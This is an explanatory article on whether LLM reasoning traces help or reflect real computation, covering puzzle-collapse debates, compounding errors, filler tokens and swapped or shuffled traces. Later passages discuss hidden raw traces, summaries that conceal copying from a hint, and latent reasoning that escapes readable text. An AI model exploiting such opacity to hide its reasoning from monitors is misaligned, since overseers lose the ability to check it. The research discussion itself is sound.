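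Partial success on the large puzzles doesn't count in the plot. A list of 255 moves with one illegal move counts as wrong, just like one that fails at the start.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It argued that the reported collapse resulted mainly from the test design. The first objection was that long Hanoi solutions run into the output limit.

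At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. The limit of 64,000 tokens rules out 13 disks but cannot explain failures at 8. An earlier version of the comment relied on the assumption that models wrote out the list of moves again at every step, which would have capped solutions at six or seven disks. Lawsen corrected this and accepted that most models failed well before the limit, but argued that they chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

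Some answers may have broken off early, but the simulator results suggest that most failed for another reason. On eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and a list that was correct until it broke off would contain no illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran puzzles of up to eight disks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models with a 30,000-token budget, and also found that the token limit was not the main cause of failure.

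Apple's researchers later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The 12-disk results remain doubtful because the prompt required the complete list of moves in the trace and again in the answer, and two copies would take about 81,900 tokens.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position the model had reached. The model had ten attempts at each size and still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal. Answer length therefore wasn't the only problem, although an attempt still succeeded only if every stage was right.

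The second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Apple's researchers had counted models as failing for not solving these cases. The researchers have since restricted the results to fewer than six pairs. Their main finding on this puzzle still holds, because most of the models they tested were already failing at three pairs, which is solvable.

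Not every model of the time failed in this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with up to three pairs and a boat for two. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easy despite its size, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. No actor is separated from their agent, and the same two crossings repeat until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings are safe and the model has to search for one.

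The third objection was that listing every move tests whether a model can keep going through a long output more than whether it understands the puzzle. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did this with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm figures. The models can evidently write out the method, but they may have memorised the program, which is a standard textbook exercise.

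Apple's own results support the same conclusion. When the researchers put the recursive algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before, so the failures probably didn't come from not knowing the method. The models could state it but could not apply it correctly for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues consider this a failure of reasoning, since following given steps should be easier than finding them, while Lawsen calls the task a test of typing. Neither description fits well, because a model that puts a large disk on a small one has made a mistake about the position of the disks, which is more than a typing problem, but it may still understand the puzzle.

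Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on Checker Jumping to show that the result was not specific to the Tower of Hanoi. But the algorithm they supplied there tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. A model that fails at this search may still be able to follow prescribed steps.

Lawsen also noted that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder in general, so a model that followed the instructions may have used its tokens on a harder problem than the one the simulator checked.

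### How a steady error rate can look like a collapse

A solution with hundreds of moves can fail even if the model rarely makes a mistake. If each move is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a faultless solution for $n$ disks is

$$P = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% reliable per move | 99.9% reliable | 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
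| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. If the model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, its chance of success falls from 88% with seven disks to 77%, 60%, 36%, 13% and finally 2% with twelve. On a graph of success against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally reliable on every move.

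*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measures how long a model can go without an error by its "horizon length", the number of steps at which its chance of a faultless run drops below a threshold such as 50%. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the 50% horizon is about 693 moves. Making errors ten times rarer makes the horizon about ten times longer, but in Tower of Hanoi that adds only three or four disks.

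The shape of the drop is therefore weak evidence of how a model solves the puzzle. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) propose that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. But the paper also gives the formula above and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse. By that formula, even a model that applied the right method throughout and made only rare mistakes would fail abruptly.

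However, a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right on five disks. On 10 disks its first error often came around move 100, but on 12 disks it came before move 50. If the model made an error about every 50 moves, it would have only a 53% chance of solving five disks. It must therefore have made errors more often on the larger puzzles, even early in the solution.

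Apple's researchers also tested whether random word choice caused the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. It failed every eight-disk attempt at this setting, whereas with random choice it had solved 18.2% of them and failed completely only at nine disks. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse. But the most probable token may still be wrong, so the model can make mistakes without randomness. The test also has only one eight-disk puzzle, and at temperature zero the model should give nearly the same answer to it every time. The result therefore does not rule out an accumulation of small errors.

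Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that errors accumulate in this way. They kept the puzzle at ten disks and lengthened the answer by increasing *c*, the number of opening moves they asked for. They shuffled the disks' labels to prevent models from reciting a memorised solution, and supplied a simple rule for working out which disk to move from the move's number in binary. Move 12, for instance, is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still fell as the number of moves grew.

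They found that independent errors did not fit the data well. In their model, a transformer takes in small amounts of irrelevant information as it reads, and writes a wrong token once the combined disturbance crosses a threshold. The resulting accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

where $r$ is the amount of noise, $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, and $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ are the complete and incomplete gamma functions. When $q$ is 2, this reduces to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A steady error rate that also gave 63% at 100 moves would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Correlated errors can therefore produce a flatter start and a steeper drop.

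Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that small random errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, cause the collapse. The experiment shows that the models fail on long lists even with a simple rule to follow. The fit is weaker evidence, because a formula with two adjustable parameters can match many falling curves. The formula also failed completely for one of the three models on ordinary addition.

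### One move at a time

If long answers cause the errors, a model that makes only one move per call should be more reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move in each call, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The error rate stayed about the same as they added disks. Among GPT-4.1 mini's short responses, it was around 1 in 1,000.

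This suggests that adding disks does not make a single move harder. The early errors in Apple's large puzzles probably come more from having to produce the whole solution in one answer. The shorter traces could also contribute, since a model that works out less before writing its list is more likely to get a move wrong. But the two studies used different models, so this is only a plausible reading.

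An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still make a 20-disk puzzle, with 1,048,575 moves, impossible in practice. Meyerson and colleagues therefore made repeated calls for every move until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of the rest. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of getting all $s$ moves right is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

At 99.9% reliability, a two-vote lead would give about a 35% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and a three-vote lead would give a 99.9% chance. The system required a three-vote lead, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and solved the whole puzzle without an error. The votes were not fully independent, since the same wrong answer came up more than once for some moves, and one move took 18 rounds to settle.

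Here a surrounding program passed the position from one model call to the next and compared the answers, so the result does not show that a model could write a million correct moves by itself. But given this result, it is hard to argue that the models in Apple's tests were unable to choose a legal move.

*LEAD* (2026) has the model write out the position after every move, so a checker can distinguish a wrong move from a correct move followed by a wrongly recorded position. A plain list of moves, as in Apple's tests, does not show the difference.

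*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a 196-step calculation of MD5, a standard checksum, as evidence against the view that compounding errors must make long runs fail. However, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete all 196 steps correctly 82% of the time, so this success is compatible with a small, steady error rate. The system also repeated its arithmetic and compared the results, much as Meyerson and colleagues did with moves.

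### Newer models on the same puzzles

Newer models tend to fail at higher levels of difficulty than older ones. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping, in steps of increasing difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models that broke down at lower levels. GPT-5 Pro did best, answering about 80% of all the puzzles correctly, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with over 70%. Both also handled River Crossing at levels where the other models often failed.

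The models ranked differently on different puzzles. At level 4 of Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded while GPT-5 Pro and the rest failed. The study also counted an answer as a "collapse" if it was unreadable or incomplete when the token budget ran out, so a high collapse rate does not necessarily mean that a model lost track of the puzzle.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He added that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", but the article gives no supporting test results. Utsho and colleagues' results cannot settle whether he is right, because the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5 Pro.

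The statement is plausible for puzzles of the size Apple used. A model that made one error per 10,000 moves would solve the ten-disk puzzle 90% of the time. Recent progress on Snowflake puzzles also supports it. But if newer models still make occasional errors and do not correct them, the collapse has only moved to larger puzzles. Subbarao Kambhampati similarly describes the collapse as an "inference horizon" that newer models have pushed back unevenly.

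Rerunning Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model could test this if the rerun recorded where the first error occurs as well as whether the final answer is right. If errors are rare and their rate stays the same as the puzzle grows, the model is applying the method with occasional slips. If the rate rises, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the problem Apple's researchers found remains. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

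## Right answers with wrong or meaningless steps

In Apple's puzzles, the list of moves was the answer, but on most tasks the steps and the answer are separate, so a model can get one right without the other. Researchers have used this to test whether the meaning of a trace helps a model, or whether other text in its place would help as much. They have replaced steps with dots, trained models on traces from unrelated problems, and scrambled the words of correct traces.

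### Dots in place of steps

Filler tokens are tokens without content, such as a row of dots, used in place of reasoning steps. They give a model extra positions to compute in. They did not help the large models of 2022 and 2023. Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did no better than ordinary prompting, and later tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had the same result.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to solve problems with a row of dots before the answer. In their main task, the model gets a list of numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. It has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero if you add each column separately and keep only the last digit. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. On lists of 12, a model with 34 million parameters was always right with dots. Without them, it scored 66% even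 after five times as many training steps, a result the researchers describe as nearly random.

The dots help because a transformer processes all positions in parallel. It can add the first two numbers at one dot, the first and third at another, and so on. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether a third number brings that sum to zero, and then it only has to check whether any dot has a match. To test whether the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model except for its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

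Dots can't replace every kind of step. Later tokens can build on a written result, but a dot is the same whatever the model computed there, so dots allow more computation in parallel but no additional sequential steps. In theory, a transformer with dots still can't solve problems outside TC⁰, which probably include tracking the five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

The small models also needed the right training examples. They learned to use dots when half the examples had the sums of pairs written out instead. When they trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When the steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, as they do in most human working, eight of nine models failed to learn to use the dots.

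Recent large models benefit from filler without any such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Adding filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains in the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but by only three percentage points on questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Counting and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help.

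Brauer and colleagues also decoded the most likely number from the activations at each dot. In the additions, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum did not. They then copied the activations at the dots from one question into another. In simple additions, the model gave the other question's answer outright in 13% of cases, and that answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token. The dots therefore held information that affected the answer, though the model evidently did not rely on them alone.

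When the model wrote out its steps for the systems of equations, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values formed through the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. This fits the theory that dots allow more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, and it fits the large losses that He and colleagues found when they replaced finished traces with filler.

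### Traces from another maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested traces that look meaningful but belong to a different problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of cells to explore and gives each cell $n$ the score

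$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to the cell and $h(n)$ is the distance from there to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly closes the cell with the lowest score and adds its neighbours to the list, until it closes the goal. Each line of a trace records one addition or closure, so a program can replay the search and reject a trace that, for instance, enters a wall.

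For some models, the researchers shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but was paired with another maze's search trace. The table shows the share of test mazes that the models solved.

| Traces in training | Trained and tested on mazes without loops | Trained and tested on grids with random walls | Trained on random walls, tested on caves |
|---|---|---|---|
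| None | 10.0% | – | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they solved more mazes than the models trained on correct traces and far more than the model trained without traces. A trace could therefore help these models even if it was for a different maze.

One possible explanation is that a swapped trace works like a row of dots. Its text contains no information about the current maze, but it gives the model thousands of positions to compute in. Correct traces may also have hindered the models trained on them, because they are harder to write. Across five kinds of test maze, 31–36% of the traces from those models were malformed, compared with 4–10% from models trained on swapped traces.

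The advantage of swapped traces disappeared when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text. Trained on paths alone, without traces, it solved 99.7% of familiar mazes, so adding traces could hardly improve on that. On unfamiliar mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% without traces. On caves, it did best without traces (61.5%) and worst with swapped ones (38.1%). Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, because the original model solved only 1.3% of familiar mazes and training on swapped traces greatly improved that. But training on paths alone improved it just as much, so there is no sign that the swapped traces helped.

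Models trained on correct traces usually wrote valid ones for the familiar mazes they solved, including 98% of the time for mazes without loops. Valmeekam and colleagues take anything short of 100% as evidence that validity doesn't reliably predict a correct path, which is a strict standard. Their results on harder mazes are more persuasive. One model, trained on searches of up to 3,500 tokens, solved 68% of held-out mazes in that range, and 88% of those solutions had a valid trace. It solved 16% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only 52% of those solutions had a valid trace.

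Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, did not make the traces more valid. For the model trained on random walls, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%.

Trace length was also a poor guide to how much search a maze needed. A model trained on mazes solved only five of 100 open grids where the path was trivial, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

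### School mathematics that a program can check

Puduppully and colleagues, a group that includes Kambhampati, ran similar tests on iGSM, a collection of artificial school-mathematics problems. One of their examples, reworded, is:

> Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

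The ileum is part of the small intestine, and a real manatee has one. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, and every value is between 0 and 22.

| Quantity | What it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | Ilea per manatee | 18 + 3 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Manatees per salt marsh | 21 |
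| Organs per manatee | Salivary glands and ilea per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | Manatees per salt marsh and organs per manatee | 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14 |

The program that generates the problem stores these relations as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it. The graph includes the walruses, but no arrow leads from them to the answer. The text doesn't define the last two quantities in the table as sums or products, so the model has to work out that a manatee's organs are its ilea and its salivary glands.

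The program that checks the traces applies the four tests described earlier. In the manatee problem, these mistakes would fail them:

| Check | A mistake that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Every name in a step has an earlier definition | Using organs per manatee before defining it |
| Each step uses exactly the inputs in the graph | Adding manatees per salt marsh to ilea, instead of adding salivary glands |
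| The arithmetic is right | Writing 21 × 16 = 15 |
| The trace ends with the quantity in the question | Stopping at organs per manatee |

There are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands, so the second mistake would not change the answer, and a solver like those that grade logic puzzles would not detect it. The iGSM checker also misses some errors because it doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. In one problem about an anteater enclosure, the model multiplied the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile, and the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard. The trace passed despite its wrong answer because the model had used all the right inputs.

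### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on valid traces with no unnecessary steps. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, compared with five for the manatee problem. They then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
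|---|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of those traces that passed every check of form and arithmetic | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. A reader could find the errors in 384 of these traces only by comparing them with the problem. Nearly all of these 384 had a step with the wrong inputs. In 234, the wrong input or the result happened to have the right value. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. For example, one trace multiplied the number of mitral valves in a cheetah by the cell count of a different organ, but that cheetah had no mitral valves, so the product was zero either way.

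Such luck is unusually common in iGSM. Its numbers have only 23 possible values, and multiplying by zero always gives zero, so a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. With ordinary numbers, more of these errors would probably have produced wrong answers, lowering the 31.6%.

Most of the other 366 traces contained something the checker could not parse. Some of these errors were small, such as a capital U in one trace that had defined a lowercase u, but a single error is enough to make a long trace invalid.

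On the hardest problems, valid traces were still more likely to end in a correct answer. From the published counts, 94% of the valid traces at 23 operations did so, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. A correct answer became weak evidence of a valid trace, but the two were still related. Training for twice as long made little difference.

### Training on shuffled and swapped traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. They shuffled part of a trace by putting all the tokens of its opening sentences in random order, and they swapped traces by giving each problem the trace from another problem. The table shows the share of correct answers.

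| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

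The model trained on traces with 10% of their sentences shuffled learned to write a scrambled opening followed by normal steps. None of its traces passed the checker, but it was as accurate as the model trained on clean traces. A trace can therefore be useful without being valid or even fully readable. The content may still have mattered, because the scrambled opening contained the names and values, such as the 18 in the manatee problem, and the later steps were in order. Accuracy fell as the researchers shuffled more of the trace, and training on fully shuffled traces led to much lower accuracy than training on no traces.

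The swapped traces had nothing to do with the problems. When asked how many bones a shark has, the model wrote three steps about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, all equal to zero, then correctly answered 11. It wrote almost the same steps before correctly counting the animals in a newt enclosure.

As Puduppully and colleagues point out, the swapped model reached a high accuracy of 82% on familiar problems even though its traces were never valid. But the model trained with no traces scored 88%, so the swapped traces did not help and may have done some harm. More than half of these problems needed five operations or fewer, and the model without traces solved nearly all of those. At 15 operations, the swapped model scored 20%, not far above the 15% it would have scored by always answering 0.

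In the mazes, by contrast, models trained from scratch did far better with swapped traces than with none. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence, while an unfamiliar maze is only a different layout of the same grid. If swapped traces work like dots, they should help more with unfamiliar layouts than with longer sequences of calculations. The maze model without traces may also have been unusually weak, since Qwen3-8B learned to solve nearly all such mazes from the paths alone.

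Meaningful steps greatly improved accuracy on longer iGSM problems. At 20 operations, the model trained on clean traces was right 83% of the time, compared with 17% for the model trained on swapped traces and 18% for the model trained without traces.

### Leaving out what the question doesn't need

Tian Ye and co-authors, who created iGSM, found that models trained on it compute only the quantities a question needs. They took this as evidence that the models plan. But the training traces never contain anything unnecessary, so the models could have learned to do this from the traces.

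Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, 60% of its traces included unnecessary steps, compared with 0.1% for the original model. It answered 69% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58% for the original, although results on those problems varied by ten percentage points between training runs.

They also tested whether the original model could omit steps that a changed question made unnecessary. Training questions always ask for the quantity at the end of the chain, which in the manatee problem is organs per salt marsh. If the question asks for salivary glands instead, the last two steps are unnecessary. On changed questions generated from 20-operation problems, the share of correct answers with an unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more unnecessary steps to omit,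 it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the end of the original chain.

Over 90% of the model's correct answers to these questions had no unnecessary steps, even though it had never trained on a question about the middle of a chain. Puduppully and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that it fails to avoid unnecessary steps on such questions. The extra steps do show that it sometimes followed its usual procedure instead of doing only what the question required.

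All these results come from small models and synthetic problems, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying them directly to frontier systems. They also did not test faithfulness.

### Kambhampati's case against calling traces thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that describing traces with words such as "thinking" is harmful. Users may trust a wrong answer because the text before it sounds thoughtful. Researchers may treat a longer trace as a sign of more effort, or work on making traces sound more human. They prefer the term "intermediate tokens" and recommend checking the answer itself, ideally with an independent program.

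They don't claim that this text can never have a meaning people can understand. Models learn from human writing, so their traces will often resemble human working, but the resemblance may be accidental and people shouldn't rely on it. Their argument doesn't cover commands that a model sends to other software, which that software must be able to interpret, or research into how the tokens help the model.

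They suggest treating the trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task $T$, the addition $PA$ is worth writing if

$$P(\text{correct answer} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{correct answer} \mid T)$$

A trace that meets this condition is useful, but it may not be valid or faithful. The added text doesn't even have to be language. Kambhampati and colleagues point to gibberish strings that make models ignore their safety training when added to a prompt.

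In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati proposed that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He compared a trace to the words people mumble to jog their memory, where the exact words barely matter, though related ones may help. On this view, the trace makes the model more likely to produce familiar pieces of written reasoning and combine them into an answer. This would help explain the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where developers can check results automatically and train models on the successful ones.

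The hypothesis is hard to test in this form, because almost any mixture of recall and calculation lies between pattern matching and reasoning. The idea that the words in a trace barely matter is easier to test, and the iGSM results count against it for long problems. Puduppully, Kambhampati and colleagues write that the meaning of traces matters when a model has to go beyond its training problems.

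Kambhampati and colleagues also say that no theory connects the meaning of these tokens to the answer, except that each token changes the probabilities of later tokens. This understates the theory of written steps, which explains why a model must write down intermediate results to solve some long problems, though not necessarily in a form that people can read.

### Evidence that content matters

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested whether a trace's usefulness depends on the number of tokens or their content. For each of 25 models, they sampled many answers to the same question and paired a short trace with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. If extra tokens helped just by giving the model more computation, the longer traces should have led to more correct answers. On competition problems, reasoning models outside DeepSeek's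 distilled series were about half a percentage point less accurate with the longer trace. The distilled DeepSeek models were about two points more accurate with it. In these models, the extra text in successful traces was more likely to contain checks, while restating and elaborating made no difference.

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid wrote concise and wordy versions of traces, replaced every number with a placeholder, and had a model give the answer. The wordy versions helped somewhat, but the same amount of filler produced none of that gain. This is consistent with the results with dots, because Brauer and colleagues compared filler with no text, while Wang and Reid compared it with more explanation in an existing trace. Wang and Reid also used models of at most 32 billion parameters here, far smaller than DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2.

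Model size and training also affect how widely Kambhampati's evidence applies. A small model trained from scratch on mazes learns only what its traces and paths contain, whereas a frontier model has been trained on a vast amount of human reasoning in which the steps support the conclusion. Qwen3-8B, the only pretrained model in the maze experiments, did better on some unfamiliar mazes with correct traces but gained nothing from swapped traces. All the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that findings from smaller open models may not apply to the latest systems. Kambhampati's group studies small models because a program can check their traces completely.

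Frontier models have also produced results that are hard to explain as simple retrieval. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, so it can't have found the finished proof in its training data. This is consistent with Kambhampati's account, since a model could combine familiar steps into something new. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and pointed to its published chain of thought. But the published text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so readers can't use it to check whether the original steps were valid.

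## What readers are shown and what never becomes text

The text that OpenAI published with the unit distance proof was not the model's own trace. Developers of leading commercial models normally keep the raw trace and show users a summary. Some of the computation never becomes text, because it takes place in the model's activations between one token and the next. This is called latent reasoning, and researchers who worry that it will replace written steps call it "neuralese".

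### Summaries and raw traces

OpenAI has withheld the raw traces of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine. But anyone can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and read their full traces, and the company sometimes publishes short extracts from other models' traces in its safety documents.

A summary of a reasoning trace can leave out the sentence that shows where an answer came from. Suppose a model solving the island puzzle writes in its raw trace, "The note says A is a knave and B is a knight, so I'll go with that and check it." The whole summary might be "The model used A's statement to work out that B is a knight." A user who saw only the summary would think the model had derived the answer, but a developer who read the raw trace could see that it came from the note. If the model had picked up the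 answer from the note in a single pass and then written a derivation that didn't mention the note, the developer would miss the copying too.

Sometimes there is no summary either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found up to 80% of summaries missing when it ran GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks. Outsiders who monitor a model through its summaries would then have little to examine.

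The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outsiders can't see how the model found its proof without the raw trace, but mathematicians can still check whether the proof is correct, because a proof has to contain every step that its conclusion needs.

Few other answers include their own justification in this way. Melanie Mitchell notes in Quanta Magazine that scientists already use AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, even though they can't follow its calculations. But she wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them when the results are hard to check.

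### More computation per written token

A looped transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, sends the output of a block of layers back to the start of the block and runs the block again, perhaps several times, before it produces a token. An ordinary transformer uses each layer only once per token. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), cites a Google paper in which *k* layers looped *L* times came close to an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks. Twelve layers looped four times would do about as much sequential work per token as 48 layers, while storing the weights of only twelve.

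Rows of dots let a model compute more in parallel, but loops let it do more steps in sequence. In the shell game, a looped model could apply more swaps before it had to write down the order of the cups, and the intermediate orders would exist only as activations.

If the number of loops is fixed, a long enough list of swaps will still exceed what the model can do in one pass, and the model will have to write something down. Some researchers have proposed a more radical design, continuous latent chain of thought, which removes this limit. It feeds the model's final activations back in as the next input, with no token in between, and can do so for as many steps as a written trace would have had.

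### Opaque serial depth

How much sequential work can a model do without writing anything a person could read? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to put a number on this. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and define the depth of the function *f* that it computes as

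$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it from input to output. Depth is measured along the longest path because the operations on it must happen one after another, while other operations can run in parallel. The size limit rules out a giant lookup table of every possible answer. The *opaque* serial depth is the greatest depth between one point where the computation becomes readable, such as a written token, and the next.

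Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply by a weight, apply a simple function | 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds of pairs, apply the function | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds of pairs | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

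The same kind of count gives 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, at the longest input each accepts. Doubling the input adds only 20 to the larger figure. These counts are upper bounds. A different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps, and a model may not use all of its depth.

Opaque serial depth is more informative for comparing designs. In an ordinary transformer, it grows with the number of layers and only slightly with the length of the text. In a recurrent network, which passes activations from one token to the next, it also grows in proportion to the length. Continuous latent chain of thought increases it drastically if nobody can read the latent steps. A permanent memory that nobody can read makes it unlimited, because the memory's contents could depend on any amount of earlier computation.

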